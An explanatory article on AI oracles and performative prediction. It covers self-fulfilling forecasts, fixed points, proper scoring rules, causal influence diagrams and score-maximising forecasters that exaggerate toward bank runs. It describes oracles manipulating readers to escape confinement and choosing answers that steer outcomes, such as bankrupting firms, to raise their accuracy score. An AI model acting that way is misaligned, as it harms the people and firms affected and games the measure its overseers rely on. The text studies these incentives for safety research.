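# Whether a question-answering system has an incentive to influence the world with its answers

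## Predictions that change what they predict

A question-answering system, or oracle, is an AI system whose only way of acting on the world is to answer questions. Its answers can still change the events they describe, because people use them to decide what to do. For example, if an oracle puts a bank's chance of failure at 80%, depositors who hear this have a reason to withdraw their money, which can make the bank more likely to fail.

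If the developers reward the oracle for being right, a self-fulfilling answer scores well, possibly better than the system's best guess about what would have happened if nobody had heard the answer. The debate over oracles is about whether such a reward creates an incentive to influence the world, and whether a trained system would act on that incentive.

### Why build a system that only answers

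The case for oracles, systems that only answer questions, starts from a worry about systems that do more. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, see no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines. A much more intelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to shape the future according to them, and giving such a system the right goals has proved harder than researchers expected. They therefore examine restricting the system to answering questions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended goals on their own. Oracles are attractive because a person can check or ignore each answer before anyone acts on it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the current hope that a system that only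 states its beliefs should never acquire the drive to change the world that makes goal-directed agents dangerous.

Even the people who proposed the restriction doubted that it was enough. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains that a perfectly confined system can still affect the world through its answers.

Their own model assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and at least one possible output that would lead its users to let it out. The oracle picks that output. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, which they chose to be pessimistic, so the model is useful for testing safeguards but weak evidence about what real systems will do. The worry about self-fulfilling answers requires only that a system is scored for accuracy and that readers react to its answers. The system doesn't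 need a goal of escaping or a superhuman talent for manipulation.

### An older dispute about public forecasts

A self-fulfilling prediction brings about the event it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) gave the standard example, a parable about the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by what astronomers predict about it.

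A self-defeating prediction prevents the event it predicts. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes an example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch land to other crops, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Both the rumour and the wheat forecast are performative predictions, which are predictions that change the probability of what they predict.

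Merton also observed that after a bank collapses, whoever predicted the collapse can cite it as proof of having been right all along. This matters for any system whose developers judge it by its record, because the prediction counts as correct whether the bank failed because it was insolvent or because people called it insolvent. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) separates the two cases by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the bank would have survived with calm depositors, the belief caused the failure rather than reflecting a failure that was coming anyway. Nobody can make that comparison for a single bank, which fails or survives only once, but researchers can make it where they control who believes what. In Biggs's example, experimenters pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare their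 results at the end of the year with those of the rest.

The most sweeping claim in this literature, and one of the earliest, comes from the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), he argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, partly because a widely believed forecast sets off reactions that falsify it. He compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and his adversary, where each man's best move depends on what the other expects him to do. The forecaster can try to allow for the reaction, but people then react to the corrected forecast too, and the corrections seem to have no end.

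Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper the same year on election polls, replied to this problem. Both papers assumed a forecaster who could predict correctly in private, and asked whether publication must make the prediction wrong. They concluded that the forecaster need not keep correcting for the public's reaction forever, because under fairly general conditions at least one forecast is still right after everybody has heard it and reacted.

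### The reaction function and its fixed points

The simplest case is a forecaster who announces a probability *p* for a single event. Let *f(p)* be the true probability of the event once *p* is public, where *f* is called the reaction function. If nobody reacts, or the reactions do not affect the event's probability, *f* is constant. The announcement is still correct after it is made public when *f(p) = p*, and such a *p* is called a fixed point.

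Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wheat growers would produce a glut with probability 0.7 without a forecast, and that announcing a probability *p* changes the true probability to *f(p)* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster publishes the private estimate of 0.7, the true probability falls to 0.55. Announcing 0.55 instead reassures the growers somewhat, and the probability becomes 0.625. Announcing 0.625 gives 0.5875. This is Morgenstern's endless series of corrections, but here the corrections shrink and the announcements converge on 0.6, where the announced probability equals the true one.

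A fixed point would exist with other numbers too, as long as the true probability *f(p)* varies continuously with the announced probability *p*. On a graph of *f*, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the announced and true probabilities are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because *f(0)* is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because *f(1)* is at most 1. Since the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to many variables. The theorem requires that the reaction be continuous and that the predicted quantity have finite limits, which a probability always has.

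The curve may also meet the diagonal several times. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. They will invest more if the answer is higher. The curve crosses the diagonal downwards at 0.1, upwards at 0.8 and downwards again at 0.9, so announcing any of these numbers makes it correct. But 0.8 is unstable, because if the oracle announces 0.79, the true chance is lower than 0.79, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. Starting from 0.81, they lead up to 0.9. Since 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all accurate answers, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, but the choice largely decides whether the company survives.

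The number of fixed points depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models two types of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With a large enough share of hermits, the model settles into one stable outcome, which the forecaster has to discover. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even where no correct private prediction was available, so the forecaster needs credibility but no insight.

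There may also be no fixed point. Suppose the wheat economist can say only "glut" or "no glut". If the answer is "glut", the growers switch crops and there is no glut. If it is "no glut", they all plant wheat and cause one, so both answers are false. The graph is then two isolated points, one on each side of the diagonal, with no curve to cross it. Even if the economist can announce any probability, there may still be no fixed point if the growers' reaction jumps. For example, if every announcement below 0.5 makes the true probability 0.8, and every announcement of 0.5 or more makes it 0.2, no announcement is correct.

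Harel collects reasons to think that such gaps are common. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values. Newspapers round poll results, and readers round them further. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as different prices. These examples break the continuity condition, but a correct forecast may still exist, and Harel claims only that the question is open. They are also a weaker objection to an oracle that announces probabilities, because a candidate's chance of winning can vary smoothly even if the number of votes cannot. Where rounding causes only small jumps in behaviour, some announcement will still be nearly right.

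A more serious problem is that the forecaster has to know *f*. As Palacio-Vera points out, this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public prediction may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Harel adds that some reactions are inventions, which nobody could have foreseen from earlier data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit: a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Looking back on the debate, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct alternative "conceptually", which is an important qualification.

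The 1954 papers refute Morgenstern's unqualified claim of impossibility. The main remaining obstacle is the practical difficulty of learning how people will react. A very capable oracle might overcome it, since it could model its readers far better than an economist of the 1950s could. But an oracle that could do this would also know which announcements are self-fulfilling and what each of them would bring about.

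### Scoring a forecast

Developers who want accurate forecasts need a rule that scores each forecast against the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Two proper rules are standard for yes-or-no events. Let *p* be the announced probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score is −(*x* − *p*)². The logarithmic score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The best possible score under both rules is zero. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.04 under the quadratic rule and −0.22 under the logarithmic rule if the event happens, and −0.64 and −1.61 if it does not, so the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

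To see why honesty pays, let *q* be the true probability:

- Expected quadratic score: −*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *p* = *q*.
- Expected logarithmic score: *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), whose slope *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the score peaks.

Both lines treat *q* as a constant. If the announcement affects the outcome, *q* becomes *f(p)*, and the forecaster can influence the term −*q*(1 − *q*) in the quadratic score. This term is a penalty for uncertainty, largest when the event is equally likely to happen or not and zero when it is certain to happen or certain not to. The forecaster can then gain by making the outcome easier to predict as well as by predicting it accurately, and the report with the highest expected score depends on the shape of *f*.

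The choice between proper scoring rules also matters when a forecast can influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to build a proper rule from any strictly convex function *g*. For an unknown quantity *F* and a forecast *o*, the score is *g(o)* + (*F* − *o*)*g′(o)*. With *g(o)* = *o*², this becomes 2*Fo* − *o*², which differs from the familiar −(*F* − *o*)² only by the term *F*². They can ignore the difference because the oracle in their design has no influence over *F*. But suppose *F* is a share price that the forecast can influence, and the forecast comes exactly true. The familiar rule then gives a score of zero whatever the price is, while the other gives *F*², which rewards the forecaster for pushing the price up.

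### Ability, incentive and disposition

An oracle's answers can change events without the oracle trying to change them. Three separate questions are whether the answers can affect the outcome (ability), whether affecting the outcome would improve the system's score (incentive), and whether the trained system tends to choose answers for their effects (disposition).

A forecast of tomorrow's rain leads people to carry umbrellas but doesn't affect whether it rains. The oracle cannot affect the outcome that determines its score, so it has no incentive to try, and the proof that honesty is best holds. Whether the oracle can affect the outcome depends on the question, though. If the same oracle were asked how many umbrellas shops will sell tomorrow, its answer could well change the number sold.

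A system that predicts a share price can clearly influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a predicted rise could come true because investors read the prediction and bid the price up. Whether the system also has an incentive to influence the price depends on how it is scored. If the developers compare the forecast with next week's price, the answer can affect the score by moving the price. If a panel instead grades the reasoning before the market opens, the answer may move the price just as much, but the score is already fixed. Causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph, provide an exact way to check for this kind of incentive.

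Warnings are an awkward case because people want them to change the outcome. In one of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly calculates that, with existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a way to stop the asteroid. Everyone is better off, and the prediction is false. An oracle that gave a 99% chance of impact would receive a quadratic score of −0.98, close to the worst possible, for the most valuable answer it could have given. Asking for the chance of impact if nobody intervenes is closer to what people want to know, but once somebody intervenes, there is no outcome to score the answer against. Heitzig argues from such uses that influence is not in itself a problem, since people consult an oracle so that its answers will affect what they do. If that is right, and for warnings it is hard to dispute, a remedy that stops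 the answers from having any effect removes the reason for having an oracle.

An analyst can work out the incentive from the scoring rule and the reaction function without examining the system, but the disposition depends on what training has produced. A system that learned only from long-settled questions, where its answers could change nothing, might never have acquired a habit of choosing answers for their effects, even if its later use rewards doing so. A system might also acquire the habit in one setting and keep it in another where it is no longer rewarded. A string of self-fulfilling forecasts does not reveal the disposition either, because forecasts can fulfil themselves without anyone intending it. The depositors in Merton's parable destroyed their bank without meaning to and, as Biggs stresses, without realising that their own withdrawals were the cause.

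## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram of a share-price question

Suppose a trader asks an oracle what a company's shares will cost in a week, or whether the company will be bankrupt by then. Investors' reactions to either answer could make it true or false. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these questions to show how to look for an incentive to influence the world by drawing the situation as a graph and following the arrows.

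To use this method, the analyst only needs to know what affects what, not by how much, and doesn't have to look inside the system.

### The diagram, node by node

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that cannot form a loop. Each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. If somebody changes a variable from outside, the change can spread along the arrows to variables downstream, but not upstream. In a standard example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. Cutting the phone line stops the call but does not affect whether there is a burglar.

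A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks which variables an agent chooses (decision nodes) and which it aims to maximise (utility nodes). All other variables are chance nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

The share-price question needs four nodes:

- The query is the trader's question. It is a chance node, because the oracle doesn't choose it.
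- The answer is the decision node.
- The world state is what happens over the following week, including what happens to the share price. It is a chance node.
- The reward is the utility node. It depends on whether the answer turned out to be correct.

The arrows between them make the following claims:

| Arrow | What it means for the share-price question |
|---|---|
| query → answer | The oracle sees the question before answering. |
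| query → reward | Whether an answer is correct depends on what the trader asked. |
| answer → reward | The developers grade the answer that the oracle gave. |
| world state → reward | They grade it against the actual price a week later. |
| answer → world state | People read the answer and trade on it, which can move the price. |

The first four arrows would appear in a diagram of almost any forecaster whose predictions somebody checks. The fifth is there only because people read the answer before the price is settled.

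An arrow means that an effect is possible, so an extra arrow errs on the side of caution. Leaving one out is a stronger claim, that there is no effect. For instance, the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the query, which means that the oracle does not influence what the trader asks.

To turn the diagram into a model, the analyst adds the probability of each value of each node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The analyst gives the decision node no probabilities, because the agent chooses its value using a policy, which is a rule for choosing an answer to each query. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward.

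### The intervention incentive

To define an incentive, Everitt and colleagues imagine giving the agent an extra power. Besides choosing its answer, it may now also choose the probabilities that govern some other variable *X*. If the best expected reward with this power is strictly higher than the best expected reward without it, the agent has an intervention incentive on *X*. In symbols, the condition is

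max *V*(*π*, *c*) > max *V*(*π*),

where *π* is the agent's policy, *c* is its choice of probabilities for *X*, and *V* is the expected reward.

Checking this inequality requires numbers, but the graph alone can show whether an incentive is possible. A graph is "compatible" with an intervention incentive on *X* if at least one choice of probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. This has been proved to hold if and only if a directed path leads from *X* to a utility node after the analyst removes all useless information links.

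An information link is useless if the agent could do equally well without it. In the paper's main example, a fitness system recommends how many calories a user should eat. It receives the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so the analyst deletes its link to the recommendation. After that, no path leads from the estimate to the user's fitness, and the system would gain nothing by controlling the estimate.

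The same example shows that control can be valuable for two reasons. A more accurate step count would help the system make better recommendations, while more exercise would directly make the user fitter. An oracle could likewise gain from better price data or from a more convenient price, but only the second gives it a reason to change the price it is predicting.

Applying the criterion to the world state takes three steps:

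1. The oracle observes only the query. This information is useful, because the same number can be right for one company and wrong for another, so there is no link to delete.
2. An arrow leads directly from the world state to the reward, so the required path exists.
3. The path doesn't pass through the answer, so what the oracle could gain is control over the outcome rather than better information.

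Everitt and colleagues conclude from this that the system "wants to influence the world state", for example with a self-fulfilling prophecy. This goes a little further than their theorem, which establishes only that the incentive is possible. The probabilities determine whether it exists in a particular case and which answer it favours.

### A firm that fails because of the forecast

The following numbers are invented. An oracle has to say whether a firm will fail or survive, and it gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. If nobody reads the answer, the firm fails with probability 0.3. If people read "it will fail", the probability rises to 0.9, and if they read "it will survive", it falls to 0.2.

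| Answer | Chance that the firm fails | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None published | 0.3 | – |
| "It will survive" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "It will fail" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A passive predictor works out what would happen if nobody heard its answer. The firm would probably survive in that case, so the predictor answers "survive". This answer reassures people a little and is right 80% of the time. A reward maximiser answers "fail" because that answer would be right 90% of the time.

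Across a hundred such firms, the reward maximiser would get ten more answers right than the passive predictor, but seventy more firms would fail. If the developers looked only at accuracy, they would see the better record and miss the additional failures.

Let *a* be the chance of failure after the answer "fail", and *b* the chance of failure after "survive". "Fail" is right with probability *a* and "survive" with probability 1 − *b*, so "fail" earns more whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1. The chance of failure without a forecast doesn't appear in this condition, so the firm doesn't have to be close to collapse for "fail" to earn more. In the example, *a* + *b* is 1.1. If the answer "fail" raised the chance of failure only to 0.6, the sum would be 0.8, and the reward maximiser would say "survive", like the passive predictor.

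The numbers also satisfy the 2019 definition. Without extra powers, the oracle can expect a reward of at most 0.9. If it could set the firm's chance of failure, it could expect 1, either by making failure certain and answering "fail" or by making survival certain and answering "survive". Both work equally well because an accuracy reward depends only on whether the outcome matches the answer. The danger in this example comes from the investors, who react more strongly to bad news than to good.

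### Adding what the system can reach

An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it would gain from controlling that variable, even if it has no way to do so. In the share-price diagram, an arrow leads from the query to the reward, so the graph is compatible with an intervention incentive on the query. The oracle would score better if the trader asked whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but it cannot choose the question. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same objection using the example of a chess program, which always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about. They conclude that the concept overstates the incentives that shape an agent's choices.

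The 2019 paper acknowledged this and deliberately avoided the term "control incentive", which it reserved for variables that the agent can influence. It still considered other variables because a diagram is usually an approximation, and an agent may find a route that the designers left out. Players of *Super Mario World*, for example, have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code, which a diagram of the intended game would not include. So the older concept is still useful for listing what designers should protect, but it is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

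*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced the instrumental control incentive. A graph is compatible with such an incentive on a variable *X* if and only if a directed path leads from the agent's decision, through *X*, to a utility node. The part of the path before *X* represents the agent's ability to influence *X*, and the part after it represents the motive to do so. The query does not meet this criterion, because no arrow leads to it from the answer. The world state does, through the path answer → world state → reward.

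Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition behind this criterion in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They imagine that the agent makes its decision in two copies. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects everything else. If changing the first copy changes the expected reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. Simply giving the agent control of *X* would not work, because that would repeat the older test.

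In the bankruptcy example, *X* is whether the firm fails. The optimal answer is "fail", so both copies start out as "fail" and the expected reward is 0.9. Now change only the first copy to "survive". Investors hear "survive", so the firm fails with probability 0.2, but the developers still grade the answer "fail", which is now right only 20% of the time. The expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.2, so the incentive exists. The formal condition is

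E[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the reward, and *X*_d is the value that *X* would have had if the agent had made a different decision *d*. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.

The new definition also corrects an error in the other direction. Suppose the answer "fail" makes failure certain. The oracle can then expect the maximum reward of 1, so control over the firm would add nothing. Under the 2019 definition there is therefore no intervention incentive with these numbers, which is odd because the prophecy is perfectly self-fulfilling. Under the 2021 definition there is an incentive, because changing the first copy to "survive" reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0.2.

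Neither definition counts side effects, such as a movement in the share price after a panel has graded the oracle's reasoning. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the impact incentive for such cases. A variable is subject to an impact incentive when every optimal policy shifts it away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the shift contributes to the agent's reward. The graph allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision. The share price meets this condition even when a panel does the grading.

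The right fix therefore depends on what the designers are worried about. If they don't want the oracle to gain from moving the price, they can remove the path from the price to the reward. If they don't want the price to move at all, they can add a penalty for movement. But Carey points out that such a penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable it is meant to protect, because the agent now gains by keeping that variable near its baseline. An oracle with this penalty might therefore influence the price by choosing answers that keep it steady.

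### Learning from answers already known

Most question-answering systems learn from examples whose answers are already on record. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw this training, called supervised learning, with almost the same diagram. The question might be an image and the world state its label, such as the name of the object in the picture. The question, the label and the answer still affect the reward, but no arrow runs from the answer to the label, because the labels come from somewhere else.

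Suppose the developers train the bankruptcy oracle on records of firms from past decades. Its answers cannot change whether those firms failed. If 30% of firms like the one in question failed, answering "survive" has an expected reward of 0.7 and answering "fail" has an expected reward of 0.3, so the reward maximiser and the passive predictor both answer "survive".

The two criteria give different results for this diagram. Under the 2019 definition, there is an intervention incentive, because a path still leads from the label to the reward and power over the labels would raise the oracle's expected reward from 0.7 to 1. But no path leads from the answer to the label, so there is no instrumental control incentive under the 2021 definition. The 2021 definition is better for deciding whether a system has an incentive to influence the world with its answers, because it distinguishes ordinary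 supervised learning from an oracle that can bankrupt companies, which the 2019 definition does not.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add that after people start using a system trained this way, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, whether or not they do. With the invented numbers, it would keep answering "survive" even though "fail" would now be right more often. This claim is about the disposition that training produces, so the diagram cannot establish it.

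Supervised learning does not guarantee that the arrow from the answer to the world state is missing. According to the same paper, the label for an online share-price predictor may come from a market in which people have already traded on its prediction. That restores the arrow, and the incentive with it. The network and the scoring rule could be identical with or without the arrow, because its presence depends on whether anyone could act on the answer before the label was settled.

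Even then, a causal effect that exists in the world may be missing from what the algorithm is trained to optimise. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and warns that it may differ from the structure that generated the data. For example, an algorithm's forecasts could move the prices it learns from, while the algorithm treats those prices as unaffected by its forecasts. Analysts therefore need to say which structure they are drawing.

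Designers can also remove the path on purpose. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts to users and gets a reward for each click. Posts can change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that changing users' opinions no longer increases its reward.

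This works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. If its predictions include the effect of earlier posts, the incentive comes back. An oracle graded against an estimate of what the price would have been without its answer would depend on that estimate in the same way. Developers reward the counterfactual oracle only for answers that nobody reads, which breaks the path without an estimate.

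Shortening the system's horizon helps less. *MONA* (2025) uses the 2021 criterion to analyse a training method in which an agent gets no credit for the later consequences of its actions. The paper proves that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. But the agent keeps a control incentive on the state that immediately follows its action. For an oracle, the bankruptcy happens within a single question, before the reward arrives. Training the oracle to consider only the present question would remove any incentive to influence future questions, but leave intact the path from the answer through the firm to the reward.

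### How far to trust the diagram

The graphical criteria are much better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. If the diagram is correct and has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, some set of probabilities would produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues suggested that almost all probabilities would produce one, by analogy with a theorem about statistical dependence. Carey still listed this as unproven five years later.

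Proving it would not make the criteria much more informative, because even a tiny effect counts as an incentive. Suppose that the answer "fail" raises the firm's chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.31, and that "survive" lowers it to 0.29. The system then has an instrumental control incentive, but "survive" is still by far the better answer, and both the reward maximiser and the passive predictor give it. An oracle with three readers has the same diagram as one that the whole market follows. The analyst needs the probabilities to tell them apart, and with those it is easier to calculate the best answer directly.

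The analysis also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, though Carey, Langlois and colleagues say it only has to be "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. This assumption is reasonable for anticipating what more capable systems might do, but less reliable for predicting what a particular system does now. The agent's beliefs also matter, because an oracle that doesn't know people read its answers cannot exploit their reactions, even if the diagram includes a path through them.

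Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the reward "a kind of fiction" for many systems, because a system whose training ends before deployment receives no further reward and its policy no longer changes. They argue that treating such a system as if it still maximised the training reward can nevertheless predict its behaviour. If that prediction fails, the diagram may describe the objective correctly but be a poor guide to the system.

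The conclusion also depends on drawing the right arrows. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues propose that a directed path should connect two variables exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. For an oracle, the arrows into the reward are easy to check because the developers wrote the grading rule. The arrow from the answer to the world is harder to check because nobody can observe the same firm both with and without the forecast, which is the problem Biggs described for banks. Developers could get around this by publishing the answers about randomly chosen firms and keeping the other answers secret.

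Recording an agent's choices and rewards may not be enough to tell whether it has an instrumental control incentive. Carey gives an example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1, and an intermediate variable *W* always takes the same value as the choice. In one version, the reward is the choice plus *W*. In the other, the reward is twice the choice, and *W* has no effect. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *W* only in the first version. But in both versions, choosing 0 gives a reward of 0 and choosing 1 gives a reward of 2, so no record of choices and rewards can distinguish them. To find out which version is real, someone would have to change *W* independently of the choice.

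A more troubling example, which Carey credits to Paul Christiano, shows that the verdict on the same system can depend on how the analyst draws it. In Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the agent as maximising the actual reward, its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the analyst draws it as maximising its own estimate, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the system and any harm it causes are unchanged.

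An analyst can draw the same kind of diagram for an oracle that picks the answer with the highest estimated accuracy. If the oracle learned its estimates from published forecasts, it will say "fail" in the bankruptcy example regardless of how the analyst draws the diagram. A diagram without the dangerous path is therefore reassuring only if the analyst has also considered where the system's estimates come from.

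*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for adding utility nodes to a causal graph. It creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and connects that node to the variable and to whatever the variable directly causes. But the algorithm starts from an existing causal graph, so whoever draws that graph must already have decided whether an oracle's answer affects the share price.

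The single "world state" node also hides the investors who react to the answer. They make their own decisions, but the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 treat their responses as fixed. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes diagrams with several decision-makers. In its example of military deterrence, the adversary's response is represented as a decision rather than a chance event, which lets the analyst model it strategically. Modelling investors' responses the same way would allow for the possibility that they discover how the developers reward the oracle and stop taking its bankruptcy forecasts at face value. The answer "fail" might then no longer raise the chance of failure to 0.9, and the reward maximiser might have no reason to give it.

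The criteria for a single decision can give wrong results when other people are also making decisions. Carey notes that treating those people as decision-makers could rule out some incentives that the simpler diagram allows, because it restricts how they can plausibly behave. It could also reveal new incentives, because people who know an agent's policy may respond to the policy itself, and the simpler diagram has no arrow for that. As of 2024, he had left a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work.

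## What a score-maximising forecaster reports about a bank run

A causal diagram can show that an oracle might gain by changing an outcome, but which answer would score highest depends on the reaction function *f*, which the diagram doesn't specify. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a reaction function for a bank run and proves general results about forecasters who maximise a proper score.

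In their example, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

*f(p)* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product after the minus sign is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. Every other announcement is at least slightly wrong. If the newspaper announces 50%, for instance, the true chance is 47.6%.

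### The announcement with the highest score

Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic rule in which a perfect forecast scores 1. The score is 1 − 2(*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the announced probability of a run and *x* is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. If *p* is exactly right, the expected score is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The scores below come from putting the paper's function into this rule, and the paper does not list them.

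| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though the true chance is then 94.6%. This announcement is terrible for the bank, which would have faced a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper had announced 10%.

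The logarithmic rule gives much the same result. It imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who announces certainty and turns out to be wrong, so the forecaster expects the best score from announcing about 97% rather than 100%. The true chance is then about 94%, which is no better for the bank.

### Choosing an outcome and exaggerating it

The forecaster is doing two things wrong here, and they need separate remedies.

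A score-maximising forecaster has an incentive to choose between honest answers according to how predictable they make the world. Suppose it could announce only the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. It would avoid 60%, because an event with a 60% chance is hard to predict, and would be indifferent between 10% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between two others is never the best of them under any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. This is because the expected score of a correct forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability. Its graph curves upwards, so its highest value on any interval is at one of the ends.

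The other fault is exaggeration. Starting from 90%, the forecaster can gain by announcing 100%, because this frightens more depositors and makes a run easier to predict. Exaggeration also breaks the tie between 10% and 90% in favour of predicting a run. Moving the announcement from 90% to 100% raises the true chance of a run by 4.6 percentage points, while moving it from 10% to 0% lowers the true chance by only 1.9 points. This result comes from how depositors react, since the quadratic score itself does not favour bank runs. If the reaction function were mirrored, the same forecaster would announce a 0% chance of a run, and the bank would probably survive.

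Fixing the inaccuracy doesn't settle what happens to the bank, because a forecaster that could only tell the truth could still choose between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. If there is only one fixed point, the forecaster has no such choice, but it may still exaggerate.

### Why honesty stops being the best policy

The incentive to misreport comes from the way proper rules work. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the form that Armstrong and O'Rourke use, built from a convex function *G*, and *G(p)* is the expected score of announcing *p* when *p* is correct. With a true probability of *f(p)*, the expected score is *G(p)* + *G′(p)*(*f(p)* − *p*), and raising *p* slightly changes it at the rate

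*G″(p)*(*f(p)* − *p*) + *G′(p)f′(p)*.

The left-hand term rewards the forecaster for moving the announcement towards the truth, and the right-hand term rewards it for making the truth more predictable. At a fixed point, *f(p)* − *p* is zero, so a tiny misstatement barely lowers the score, but influencing the outcome can still raise it. The forecaster therefore does better by leaving the fixed point, unless the reaction or the honest score is flat there (*f′(p)* = 0 or *G′(p)* = 0).

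Setting the whole expression to zero shows how far the forecaster goes:

*p* − *f(p)* = *f′(p)* × *G′(p)* / *G″(p)*.

The error is the slope of the reaction function times the slope of *G*, divided by the curvature of *G*. For the quadratic rule this simplifies to *f′(p)*(*p* − 0.5). The forecaster pushes its answer away from 50% if readers follow the forecast, so that *f* slopes upwards, and towards 50% if they do the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

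The wheat growers from the first section are an example of the second case. There *f(p)* was 0.9 − 0.5*p*, and the only correct announcement was a 60% chance of a glut. According to the formula, the forecaster should announce 57.5%. This lower figure encourages growers to plant more wheat, which raises the true chance of a glut to 61.25%, further from even odds. The expected score rises from 0.52 to 0.5225. The forecaster therefore gains slightly by misreporting, even though there is only one honest answer and any change in the forecast moves the true chance by only half as much.

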